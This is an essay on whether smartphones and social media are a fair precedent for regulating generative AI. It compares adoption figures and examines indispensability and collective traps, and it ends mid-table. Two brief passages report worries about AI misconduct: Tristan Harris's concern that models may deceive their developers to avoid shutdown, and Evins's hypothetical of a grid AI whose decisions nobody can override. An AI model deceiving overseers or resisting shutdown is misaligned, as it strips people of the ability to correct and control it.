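# Smartphones as a precedent for AI: adoption speed, regulatory lag and how fast society adapts

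## The argument from smartphones to AI

People who want governments, schools and companies to act early on artificial intelligence (AI) often make the precedent argument. They say that smartphones and social media became part of daily life before anyone understood their effects or made rules for them. They argue that AI is now on the same course, so society should step in sooner this time.

A smartphone is a mobile phone that is also a small computer with a constant internet connection. Such phones existed before 2007, but the iPhone made them familiar. Apple (2007) introduced it that January as a handheld device combining a phone, a music player and internet access for email, web pages and maps. It went on sale on June 29, and by September Apple had announced its millionth sale.

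Social media platforms let people publish posts, pictures or videos and see what others publish, usually in an order that the company's software chooses. They are usually free because advertisers pay. On September 26, 2006, Facebook (2006) opened its site to anyone with a valid email address; until then, new users needed one from a college, company or other organisation that the site supported. Instagram, a phone app for sharing photographs, launched on October 6, 2010, and Facebook, the company now called Meta, bought it in 2012.

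Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or speech on request. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). The company OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022, inviting users to report problems and warning that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers (OpenAI, 2022).

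### The premises

Spelled out, the precedent argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Smartphones and social media spread fast.
2. They became hard to do without.
3. Sound evidence about their effects came only after that.
4. Binding rules came later still.
5. Generative AI resembles them in these respects.
6. So generative AI too will become part of daily life before anyone understands its effects, unless society acts sooner.

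The premises about spread, dependence, evidence and rules are claims about the past, and the historical record can settle many of them. Whether AI resembles the earlier technologies is a matter of judgement. The conclusion also rests on two assumptions that proponents seldom state. The first is that the delay did damage. If smartphones and social media have done little harm, the precedent gives little reason to hurry. The second is that early action would have worked, which is not obvious, since anyone who acted early would have had less evidence than the people who acted late.

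Most proponents talk about social media and mention phones in passing or not at all. Haidt, whose case comes below, is the main exception. The argument often conflates evidence about phones with evidence about the services people use on them.

Politicians took up the argument almost at once. On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), two campaigners for social media reform, reported that members of both parties agreed that Congress could not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with social media.

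### Children

The argument is most personal when it concerns children. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay (2026) asked what campaigners had learned that might apply to AI. They were writing in October 2026, a few months after Meta had reached a settlement with US states over child safety. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told them that society had done things in the wrong order. She said that "you don't unleash something on a population, figure out if it does harm" as you go along, and then apologise. She hoped that people would not "sleepwalk into this next tech revolution".

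Suskind objects to releasing a product first and learning about it afterwards, and the objection fits ChatGPT closely, because OpenAI said at launch that it wanted to learn the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses from its users. The company had already used lessons from earlier models to reduce harmful and untruthful answers, and it expected real use to reveal risks that its own staff had not thought of. If that reasoning is right, some of the learning can only happen after release. Suskind would put the learning first, roughly as regulators do with medicines. The two sides disagree about how much a company can find out beforehand and whether children should be among the people it learns from.

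Jonathan Haidt is a social psychologist whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones and social media for a rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. He told the same reporters that he had long considered AI "a much bigger threat to children even than social media". He worries about young people's attachments to chatbots and about what he calls cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to the machine. He also drew a gloomier lesson from the precedent than Suskind did, saying that if campaigners cannot win on social media, the fight over AI is hopeless.

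Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch had set out the reasoning more fully a year earlier, in their introduction to McLean's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, a post about companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. They argue that parents, legislators and courts let companies experiment on children. They say social media is now "so enmeshed in our children's lives" that removing it or making it less toxic is proving very difficult, even though by their account most parents and half of teenagers wish it did not exist. Nobody yet knows how AI companions will shape emotional development, they add, but companions are at an early stage, so there is still time. McLean accordingly proposes age limits backed by real checks, an end to sexualised or manipulative characters on apps that minors can reach, and design standards for the rest.

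By the end of October 2026, the comparison had become a slogan. *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI* (Luscombe, 2026) covered a summit held by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, where speakers included Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general.

### Institutions and power

Other proponents say little about children. They are concerned with what a government can still do about a technology once everybody relies on it.

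In *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Evins (2025), who dealt with governments on behalf of Twitter and then Meta, recalls officials struggling with platforms they did not understand. By the time they tried to regulate, the platforms were "too big, too embedded, too essential". His example for AI is electricity, where companies already use AI to manage power grids and forecast outages. He imagines that a system might favour industrial customers over homes at peak demand, or that its rapid decisions in an emergency might cut off power to entire regions, with nobody able to explain them or override the system. He gives no case of either happening, but his point about timing does not depend on these scenarios, because a regulator who finds a fault in something essential cannot simply switch it off.

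Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the argument in more detail in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, they blame the damage from social media on five attributes that they say AI shares. Advertising paid for the platforms and so rewarded whatever kept people looking. Targeted advertising required surveillance. Virality favoured provocative posts. Lock-in kept people on Facebook because their friends were there, and monopolization followed. Sanders and Schneier expected AI conversations to include advertisements, which users could hardly tell from good recommendations. They also expected AI assistants to need a great deal of personal information, which would make users reluctant to start again with a rival. Part of this has come true. As Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social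 Media Never Got*, OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

Luca Belli co-founded the Twitter team that worked on the ethics and transparency of the company's machine learning. His essay, from November 30, 2026, opens by describing a technology that people sign up for in large numbers while its makers insist that only they understand it well enough to manage it. He means social media, but expects readers to think of chatbots. His most useful point is that outside researchers depended on the platforms' permission to see internal data. No US law required the platforms to give access, and after a time they withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, and Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company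 see a conversation, while researchers can at least collect public social media posts. If Belli is right, evidence about social media came late partly because the companies held the data, as AI companies do now.

In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 2025, Tristan Harris (2025), co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called social media a "totally preventable societal catastrophe". He says that by 2017 it was obvious to him that a business model built on engagement would reward addiction and division. This is in tension with the premise that understanding came late. Sanders and Schneier similarly write of AI, "This time, we know it's all coming". On this reading, people could foresee the harm from the incentives but were unwilling to change them. Testing before release is the answer if the problem was ignorance, but it will not help much if the problem was incentives and the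 business model stays as it is. Changing the incentives would take liability law, privacy law and limits on advertising. Both explanations could be true. But Harris's certainty in 2017 was a forecast, and social media researchers still argue about whether it came true.

Harris also worries about AI problems that social media didn't have, such as models that deceive their developers to avoid being shut down. The precedent doesn't support these worries, so he has to argue for them separately.

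Nearly all of these people say there is still time, and they have been saying so for more than three years. Evins thinks time runs out once a technology is everywhere. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, think it runs out once power is consolidated in a few firms. They see Facebook's opening in 2006 as a pivotal moment, when the public took up a free service that made money from their attention and data. They want lawmakers to act now on privacy law, a right to move one's data between AI services, and taxes on AI companies to pay for some of the costs they impose on the public. Neither piece explains how to tell when it is too late. By Evins's test, that point may be close or already past, depending on how widely people use AI.

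Most proponents worked for the platforms or campaigned against them before turning to AI. They know the history first-hand and are also the people most likely to see it repeating.

### Objections

Some critics dispute the history. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) collects the work of six researchers who challenge Haidt, arguing that social media has very small effects on teenagers, that correlation does not show cause, and that adults have panicked about new media before. Others dispute the comparison with AI. Chan (2026) argues in *Principles of Social Interaction Design, Revisited for AI* that AI is not the next social medium, and *AI is (not) the new* (2026) warns that broad historical comparisons can lead regulators to apply old remedies to a technology that works differently. Harris answers the charge of moral panic by saying that people made the same charge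 about social media and kept doubting after the evidence of harm came in, but this will only satisfy someone who already accepts the evidence.

### Adoption and adaptation

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Adaptation is the set of changes in norms, skills, institutions and law that let a society benefit from a technology and limit its harm. A family that buys a car has adopted it. Society adapted to cars through driving tests, speed limits, seat belts and disapproval of drunk driving, which took decades longer.

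In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026), Haidt himself uses the car industry as a model. His co-author Jeff Hancock thinks social media is only one of many contributors to teenagers' troubles and that it also has benefits. The two have debated the question for years, but they agree that independent data are lacking. They want someone to measure the harms on each platform so that companies have a reason to design for safety.

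*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation more narrowly, as whatever reduces the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers build or how these spread. By the equivalent test for cars, seat belts count as adaptation because they save lives with the same number of cars on the road, while a minimum driving age does not because it changes who drives. The distinction matters because the precedent argument's conclusion, "act sooner", can mean either adapting sooner or limiting adoption sooner. Age limits for companion chatbots would slow or narrow adoption, as would finding out about harm before release, which Suskind prefers. Belli's outside audits and the right to move one's data would speed up adaptation without affecting adoption. Slower adoption gives institutions more time to adapt but less experience of the technology to learn from.

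## How fast smartphones and generative AI spread

Generative AI has spread roughly twice as fast as the smartphone did, measured by the share of people who use it at all. But the smartphone probably became a daily habit at least as quickly. Both measures matter when treating smartphones as a precedent for AI, because a product that most people have tried but few rely on is easier to regulate than one they use all day.

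### What the figures count

Adoption figures count each user once, so someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe last month counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. Intensity is how often and how long adopters use the technology, which researchers measure in days a week, minutes a day or hours of work. Some figures combine the two. For example, the share of all working hours that involve AI rises both when new people start using it and when existing users use it more.

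Estimates of how many people use generative AI depend on the survey question. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, reported in November 2026 that 75% of American adults had used generative AI, up from 45% two years before, and that 30% used it every day (Wham, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, 2026). In February, *Americans and AI 2026*, from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that takes no policy positions, found that 49% of adults used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The gap partly reflects nine months of growth. The CCIA's measure is also broader, because generative AI includes more than chatbots and "have used" counts people who tried it once and stopped.

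In June 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by reporting this as 57% of Americans, although a household counts even if only one member used AI.

### A survey built for comparison

The best figures for comparing AI with older technologies come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 used in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The survey has run since 2020 and copies, often word for word, the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate.

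In October 1984 the government survey began to include the question "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" and a matching one about computers at home. It repeated them in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003, and added a question on the internet in 2001. The three economists reused the computer questions, replacing the computer with generative AI. Workers answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then a second question about use outside the job. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user. Deming told the Harvard Gazette, for *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024), that this let the team compare the speed of adoption directly. With new questions, a difference between 1984 and 2024 might have come from the wording.

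They added a definition of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT, for respondents to read first, since the term was new to many. In 2024, about a quarter said they had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. The phrase "at home" was also changed to "outside your job" because people now use these tools on their phones wherever they are.

The survey's respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the general population, because Qualtrics, the company that runs the survey, draws on a panel of about 15 million people who signed up to take surveys for money. The economists set targets for age, sex, education and income, weight the answers to match the official survey, and check the results against other polls. Pew, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT.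 The economists' figure, from six to nine months later, was 29%.

The more recent numbers also agree. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots in February 2026, as did 61% of those aged 30 to 49 and 42% of those aged 50 to 64. Weighting these rates by the rough size of each age group gives about 56% for everyone from 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series published by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, stood at 57.9% in the same month. So most of the gap between Pew's 49% and the economists' latest figures, which are above 60%, comes from the over-65s, only 23% of whom use chatbots.

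The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put adoption in late 2024 at 39%, a figure that older accounts may use. The version that *Management Science* published in 2026 puts it at 45%.

For the older technologies, the economists counted from the first mass-market product. They started with the IBM PC of August 1981 for computers and with April 1995 for the internet, when commercial networks replaced the US government's. PC use among working-age adults reached about 20% after three years and 70% after 22 years. Internet use reached 20% after two years and 60% after seven, while generative AI use reached 45% after two years.

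Generative AI's lead over the PC came mainly from use outside work. By the working paper's estimates, 27% of workers used AI on the job two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used computers on the job three years after the IBM PC's. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Few families in 1984 had the money or a reason to buy a computer. The gap at work has since widened. By August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, work use of AI had reached about 44%, in a third of the time that PCs needed.

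### Against the smartphone

The government survey never included a comparable question about smartphones, so the smartphone figures come from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since May 2011 whether they own a smartphone. The table compares Pew's figures, from *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), with the economists' series for generative AI. It counts time from the iPhone's release in June 2007 for smartphones and from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for AI.

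| Share of US adults | Smartphone ownership | Years after the iPhone | Generative AI use, ages 18–64 | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | May 2011 | 3.9 | before August 2024 | under 1.7 |
| 45% | February 2012 | 4.6 | August 2024 | 1.7 |
| 55% | May 2013 | 5.9 | August 2025 | 2.7 |
| 62% | early 2015 | 7.6 | May 2026 | 3.5 |
| 67% | April 2015 | 7.8 | not yet | |
| 91% | June 2024 | 17 | not yet | |

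The levels are rounded. The AI readings were 44.6%, 54.5% and 61.8%, and Pew's reading for May 2013 was 56%. The early 2015 date is estimated by drawing a straight line between 59% in December 2014 and 67% the following April. These polls fluctuate. Measured ownership jumped eight points in those four months, and it appeared to slip from 56% to 53% within two months of May 2013. The latest AI reading, for August 2026, is 60.8%, a point below May's. With about 5,000 respondents a wave, a one-point fall could easily be chance, but it could also be the start of a plateau.

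For every adoption level that both have reached, AI took between a third and a half as long as smartphones. This somewhat overstates AI's speed advantage, because Pew's smartphone figures, unlike the AI figures, include people over 65, who bought smartphones late. Even in 2026 only 79% of them own one, against 97% of adults under 50. In 2015 perhaps 30% did. If so, ownership among adults under 65 was about 76% in April 2015, when the figure for all adults was 67%, and the under-65s must have passed 62% a year or more earlier than the table implies.

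Comparing Pew's surveys with each other avoids the problem. Pew found that 49% of all adults used chatbots in February 2026, 3.2 years after ChatGPT came out. Smartphone ownership passed the same level around the end of 2012, 5.5 years after the iPhone came out, so AI took a little under 60% as long. Pew moved from telephone polls to online, postal and mixed ones in between, but that change seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than two years.

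### Habit

Smartphone ownership and chatbot use are not directly comparable, because a smartphone costs money and its owner carries it all day, while a chatbot is free to try and someone who opens one twice a month counts as a user. Daily chatbot use might be a fairer comparison, although Pew's ownership question did not ask how often people used their phones. Most owners presumably used them every day.

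*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports how often adults used chatbots in February 2026. It found that 51% did not use them and 25% used them several times a week or less. Another 8% used them about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly, which makes 24% daily. Smartphone ownership was 35% when the iPhone was 3.9 years old, but ChatGPT was only 3.2 years old at the time of this poll. The CCIA's figure of 30% daily use comes from November 2026, almost exactly four years after ChatGPT's release. That is still below 35%, even though it covers all generative AI and comes from a trade group with an interest in finding high numbers.

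Daily use is harder to measure than adoption. In Pew's poll, about half of chatbot users are daily users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November 2026, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Some of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define daily use. Pew let people describe their own habits, while the Real-Time Population Survey counts only those who used AI on every day of the previous week. Someone who skips Sundays can therefore count as a daily user in Pew's poll but not in the other survey.

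*The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that people who used the ChatGPT app in November 2025 spent 17 minutes a day in it, up about 6% since March. Users of Google's Gemini spent 11 minutes, more than double the March figure. Epoch AI also polled US adults and found that the share using AI tools at least once or twice a week went from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November, which it describes as essentially flat. Growth had moved to countries such as India, where ChatGPT's daily users increased sevenfold in a year.

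AI's lead over smartphones looks clearest among older people. In an Epoch AI poll, about 34% of respondents aged 65 and over said they had used an AI service in the past week. Smartphone ownership in this age group reached that level only in 2015 or 2016, eight or nine years after the iPhone came out. A few months after the Epoch AI poll, however, Pew put chatbot use in this age group at 23%. The difference is partly because Epoch AI asked about AI services more broadly and sampled registered voters.

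### Depth at work

Researchers have measured how intensively people use generative AI with some care only at work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used it for work in the past week, and 6.3% of all work hours involved it, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis FRED Blog post based on the Real-Time Population Survey. If users work the same hours as everyone else, dividing the second figure by the first gives about 16% of the average user's work hours, or roughly six hours in a 40-hour week.

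A minority of heavy users accounts for much of the time spent using AI, which skews averages like that one. When the Atlanta Fed's survey asked business leaders how much they used AI in a typical week, 35% said an hour or less, the most common answer. Another 29% said between one and five hours.

The economists' later paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), finds that weekly hours of AI use per work user were flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while non-work hours per user rose a little. If that is right, AI's growing share of the working week comes from new users, while existing users' hours at work have held steady. This casts doubt on FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more, which it based on a rise in assisted hours from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3%. The paper leaves the August 2024 answers on time out of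 its chart because the answer categories changed after that wave. The August 2026 wave put assisted hours at 5.3%.

The same paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The economists showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but in only one in six do more than 70%. The share ranges from 87% of computer scientists to 5% of people who look after animals. Use is thinner for individual tasks. For two in five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do them use AI, and for fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of them do. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents for technical information.

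Workers in the same job often make different choices about whether to use AI. If an occupation could not do without a technology, nearly everyone in it would use that technology for their central tasks. A few occupations are getting close to that with AI, including software development, where 79% use it, but most are far from it.

All these figures may be too low, because people can only report AI use that they notice. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence in an email may not think of it as AI, so the economists treat their adoption estimates as a lower bound.

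### What firms report

Surveys of AI use at work differ enough to support very different claims about how fast it has spread. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's survey found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI on the job. An Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms that used some kind of AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models.

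All three can be right. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. If an economy had ten companies, nine with five employees each and one with 455, and only the large one used AI, then 10% of firms would have adopted it but 91% of workers would be at a firm that had. The American economy is somewhat like this. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are also the most likely to use AI.

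Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November it changed this to "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing and accounts. Measured adoption rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). European statisticians show companies a list of eight AI technologies and ask about each. The St. Louis Fed's economists estimate that the US survey would have found adoption of around 34% in early 2025, rather than 7%, if it had used the same method. A list reminds respondents of tools they use, and a manager who says no to "artificial intelligence" may say yes to speech recognition.

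Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's survey say they do not know whether their business uses AI. Executives know more about company policy, but Allen suspects that some now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Workers also often use AI on their own, so a firm with no AI policy or contract can still have many employees who use ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot.

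The gap persists in more recent figures. The Census Bureau's measure was 19.8% in early May 2026, with rates from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that by September more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product. Its data come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers may be quicker than most to try new tools. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

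Gallup found in February 2026 that half of US employees used AI in their role and 28% did so daily or weekly, a record according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But the Stanford lab notes that work use is falling in another series, from Hartley and colleagues.

### "The most rapidly adopted" technology in history

Generative AI is the most rapidly adopted general purpose technology in history, ahead of the car, the internet and "even the smartphone", according to CCIA's *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025). A general purpose technology is one, like electricity, that has uses across the whole economy. The claim is at least defensible when adoption is measured by number of users, but its significance is harder to judge.

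Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (July 2025) is the broadest historical check, covering how quickly American households adopted the major technologies of the last century. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of homes, and the telephone about six. Adoption times have shortened steadily since then. On the fitted trend, a technology introduced in 1900 took around 40 years to reach 70% of households, and one introduced in 2000 took around 17. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about eight years to reach 10%, twelve to reach 50% and thirteen to reach 70%. Any technology introduced in 2022 would therefore be expected to spread faster than the smartphone's predecessors did.

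ChatGPT spread much faster than predicted. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The 30% figure is probably too high, because it comes from ChatGPT's worldwide user count and the American share of visits to its website, and Pew found in 2025 that only 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. But adoption is also far ahead of the trend in Pew's data, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT by February 2026, while the trend line reaches 50% in the 2030s.

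The trend is a rough guide. Epoch AI fitted it only to technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes, mostly consumer electronics. This excludes the internet, which had not reached that level by 2005, when the data end. The comparison also sets households against individuals. One phone line served a whole family, whereas each person has to take up ChatGPT separately, so the mismatch probably makes AI's spread look slower by comparison.

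#### When the clock starts

Choosing a different start date can shrink the lead. Bick, Blandin and Deming acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were on sale in 1977, and that starting there would make the PC's spread look even slower. They chose the IBM PC because it was the first to sell more than a million units. They also disclose that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

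AI's start date is more debatable. Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and finds that this adds about two years. AI would still reach the 62% level in the table sooner than the smartphone, in 5.5 years against 7.6, but its lead in the Pew-to-Pew comparison would nearly disappear, at 5.2 years against 5.5. However, very few members of the public ever used GPT-3 directly, and if AI's count starts from a forerunner, the smartphone's should too.

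The time taken to move between two adoption levels does not depend on a start date. Smartphone ownership took about three years to go from 45% to 62%, while generative AI use took a year and nine months, a smaller lead than in the totals. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% to 56% in the two years after May 2011, or about ten points a year, the same rate as AI use between August 2024 and May 2026. Much of AI's advantage therefore came in its first year and a half, since smartphones were still expensive and new at the comparable stage.

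#### Nothing to buy

Smartphones and PCs spread as fast as people could afford them, but people could use ChatGPT for free. By April 2025 only about 5% of its users had paid subscriptions, according to Epoch AI, and as the cost of running a given model falls, companies can afford to give better ones away. A free technology spreads faster, but its adoption is weaker evidence of its value. A household that bought a PC in 1984 must have wanted one a good deal. Bick, Blandin and Deming likewise note that the similar adoption rates they found at work need not mean that AI and the PC brought similar benefits.

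Deming told the Harvard Gazette that a deeper reason may be that generative AI is built on the computer and the internet, though he called this informed speculation. Earlier technologies needed new infrastructure, such as wires to every house for electricity, and modems, cables and subscriptions for the internet. When ChatGPT launched, nearly 97% of working-age Americans lived in homes with internet access, and between 85% and 90% of adults had smartphones. It could reach 100 million users around the world within about two months because they already had everything they needed except an account. Epoch AI could find only two products that had plausibly done so faster, the game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads, both free phone apps. Unlike those two, ChatGPT was also something people used at work.

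Schools and legislatures still have to keep up with the spread of generative AI. But the smartphone is part of the cause as well as the comparison. AI spread quickly partly because companies had already spent years selling phones and building mobile networks, and the next product that runs on a phone will have the same advantage.

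## When a technology becomes hard to do without

Adoption figures do not show whether people could stop using a technology. The precedent argument depends on whether they could, because acting late does little harm if people can stop whenever they want.

A technology is indispensable when people cannot decline it without losing access, income or standing that they had before it spread. Video games are popular, but someone who never plays them loses nothing they used to have. A dishwasher is useful, but people who refuse one can wash up by hand as they always did. Cigarettes are habit-forming, but the misery of giving them up comes from the smoker's own body. A car is indispensable in a suburb where the corner shop has closed and the bus no longer runs. Even residents who dislike driving need one there, because of decisions that the shopkeeper and the bus company made.

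A smartphone can be popular, useful, habit-forming and indispensable at once, and people arguing about phones often confuse these qualities. The distinction matters because someone with a compulsive habit may need help stopping or a differently designed app, while someone who can't park without a phone needs another way to pay, such as a coin slot.

The definition is hard to apply to young people. A girl born in 2012 has never lived without smartphones around her, so the fair comparison is with what a girl her age could do in 2005. People also differ in how much they need a technology. A retired couple may manage easily without something that a courier needs every hour.

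### Radical monopoly

In his 1973 book *Tools for Conviviality*, the Austrian-born priest and social critic Ivan Illich called this problem "radical monopoly", by which he meant that a whole type of product, rather than a single company, dominates and crowds out other ways of meeting the same need, including free ones.

His example was the car, which he thought had all but ruled out walking and cycling in Los Angeles. People with cars can live further from work and shop further from home, so builders and shopkeepers spread out, and the city widens its roads to carry the traffic. As distances grow, walking becomes slower and more dangerous. People who were happy to walk then have to buy cars too, though they can still choose the brand.

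Competition between companies therefore doesn't help. Sanders and Schneier want people to have the right to move their data between AI services. This would address ordinary monopoly by helping someone switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to use neither.

Illich's concept leaves out the gains. Many people wanted a house with a garden and were glad to drive home to it. The walker's loss is real, but calling it a radical monopoly doesn't show whether it outweighs the drivers' gains.

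### When institutions withdraw the alternative

Suppose a town spends $2,000 a year maintaining a coin-operated parking meter. When 1,000 drivers use it, the meter costs $2 per driver. Then the town introduces a parking app, and 950 of them switch because it saves them a walk. The meter now costs $40 for each of the remaining 50, so the town removes it. Those 50 drivers now need a smartphone to pay for parking, though nobody set out to make one compulsory. The same arithmetic applies to bank branches and ticket counters.

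Public transport operators in Switzerland decided to scrap stamp-card tickets and the machines that validate them. A campaigner named Amgwerd told IamExpat, a news site for foreign residents, that this discriminated against people who pay in cash and people who aren't at ease with technology, such as children and the elderly.

Governments do the same. *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2024), a report by the Regierungsrat, the government of the Swiss canton of Zurich, describes a "digital first" policy that keeps paper, counters and telephones available where people need them. But it lists exceptions. Lawyers must file electronically from January 2026, and so must everyone involved in a planning case, including private citizens. Anyone seeking a grant from the canton's lottery funds must already apply online. These rules all require an internet connection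 but not a smartphone, so a person with an old computer can still comply.

Generative AI could become indispensable in this way even for people who never choose to use it. If an office replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, a caller who wants to speak to a clerk can no longer reach one. The cost argument is stronger for AI than it was for the parking meter, because staff cost far more than coin slots.

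### When non-users lose out because others use it

A technology can also become indispensable while the alternatives stay open, if its users make life worse for people who stay away. For example, a student who dislikes TikTok might be in a year group with 100 others. Using the app would take up time she values at $20 a month. Staying off it is equivalent to losing 50 cents a month for each classmate who uses it, because she misses more jokes and plans. With 10 classmates on TikTok, she loses $5 by staying off, so she doesn't join. At 40, the two losses are equal. Once all 100 have joined, she would lose $50 by staying off, so she joins and accepts the $20 loss.

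She would pay up to $20 for TikTok to disappear for everyone. But if an economist asked her how much she would need to be paid to leave, she would say $30, the difference between the two costs, and the economist might wrongly conclude that TikTok is worth $30 a month to her. She is in a collective trap, where each person is better off using a product given that others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it.

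#### What students would pay

Economists who measure the value of social media had generally assumed that non-users lose nothing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure that loss. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American college students through College Pulse, a company that runs online student panels. Their final samples were 707 students for TikTok, including 371 users, and 260 for Instagram, including 235 users.

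People can exaggerate freely when a researcher asks what an app is worth to them, so the economists used real payments. A student might be offered $100 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks. If she accepted, the next offer was lower, and if she refused, it was higher, until her answers narrowed her price to a $20 range. Under the rules, a computer would then draw an amount. If it was above her price, she could deactivate TikTok and receive that amount. Otherwise, she would keep her account and get nothing. Because the draw set the payment, overstating her price couldn't increase it and could only make her miss an offer she would have liked. The economists first practised the method with each student using the ride-hailing app Uber as an example.

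The researchers asked each student how much money she would need to quit alone, and then how much she would need if they had also asked every other participating student at her university to quit. Finally, she chose between switching off all the participants' accounts, including her own, and leaving them all on. If she chose to switch them off, she then chose between switching everyone off and leaving everyone on while receiving, say, $40. By turning down the $40, she would in effect be paying that amount to have everyone switched off.

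| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted once others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without the platform | 57% | 58% |
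| Users who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Non-users would have paid more for this, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram sample included only 25 students who did not use it.

As a check, the economists ran the same experiment on map apps. The students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps, which they would not have done if they had simply disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that only 5% would prefer a world without map apps. It also reports that 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

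#### The trap as a game

The TikTok averages can be written as payoffs in a simple game, where the average user gets $0 if nobody on campus uses TikTok. That user's payoff is −$24 if everyone uses it and −$79, or $55 less, if they alone leave. If everyone else leaves, staying is worth about $39 more than leaving.

| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
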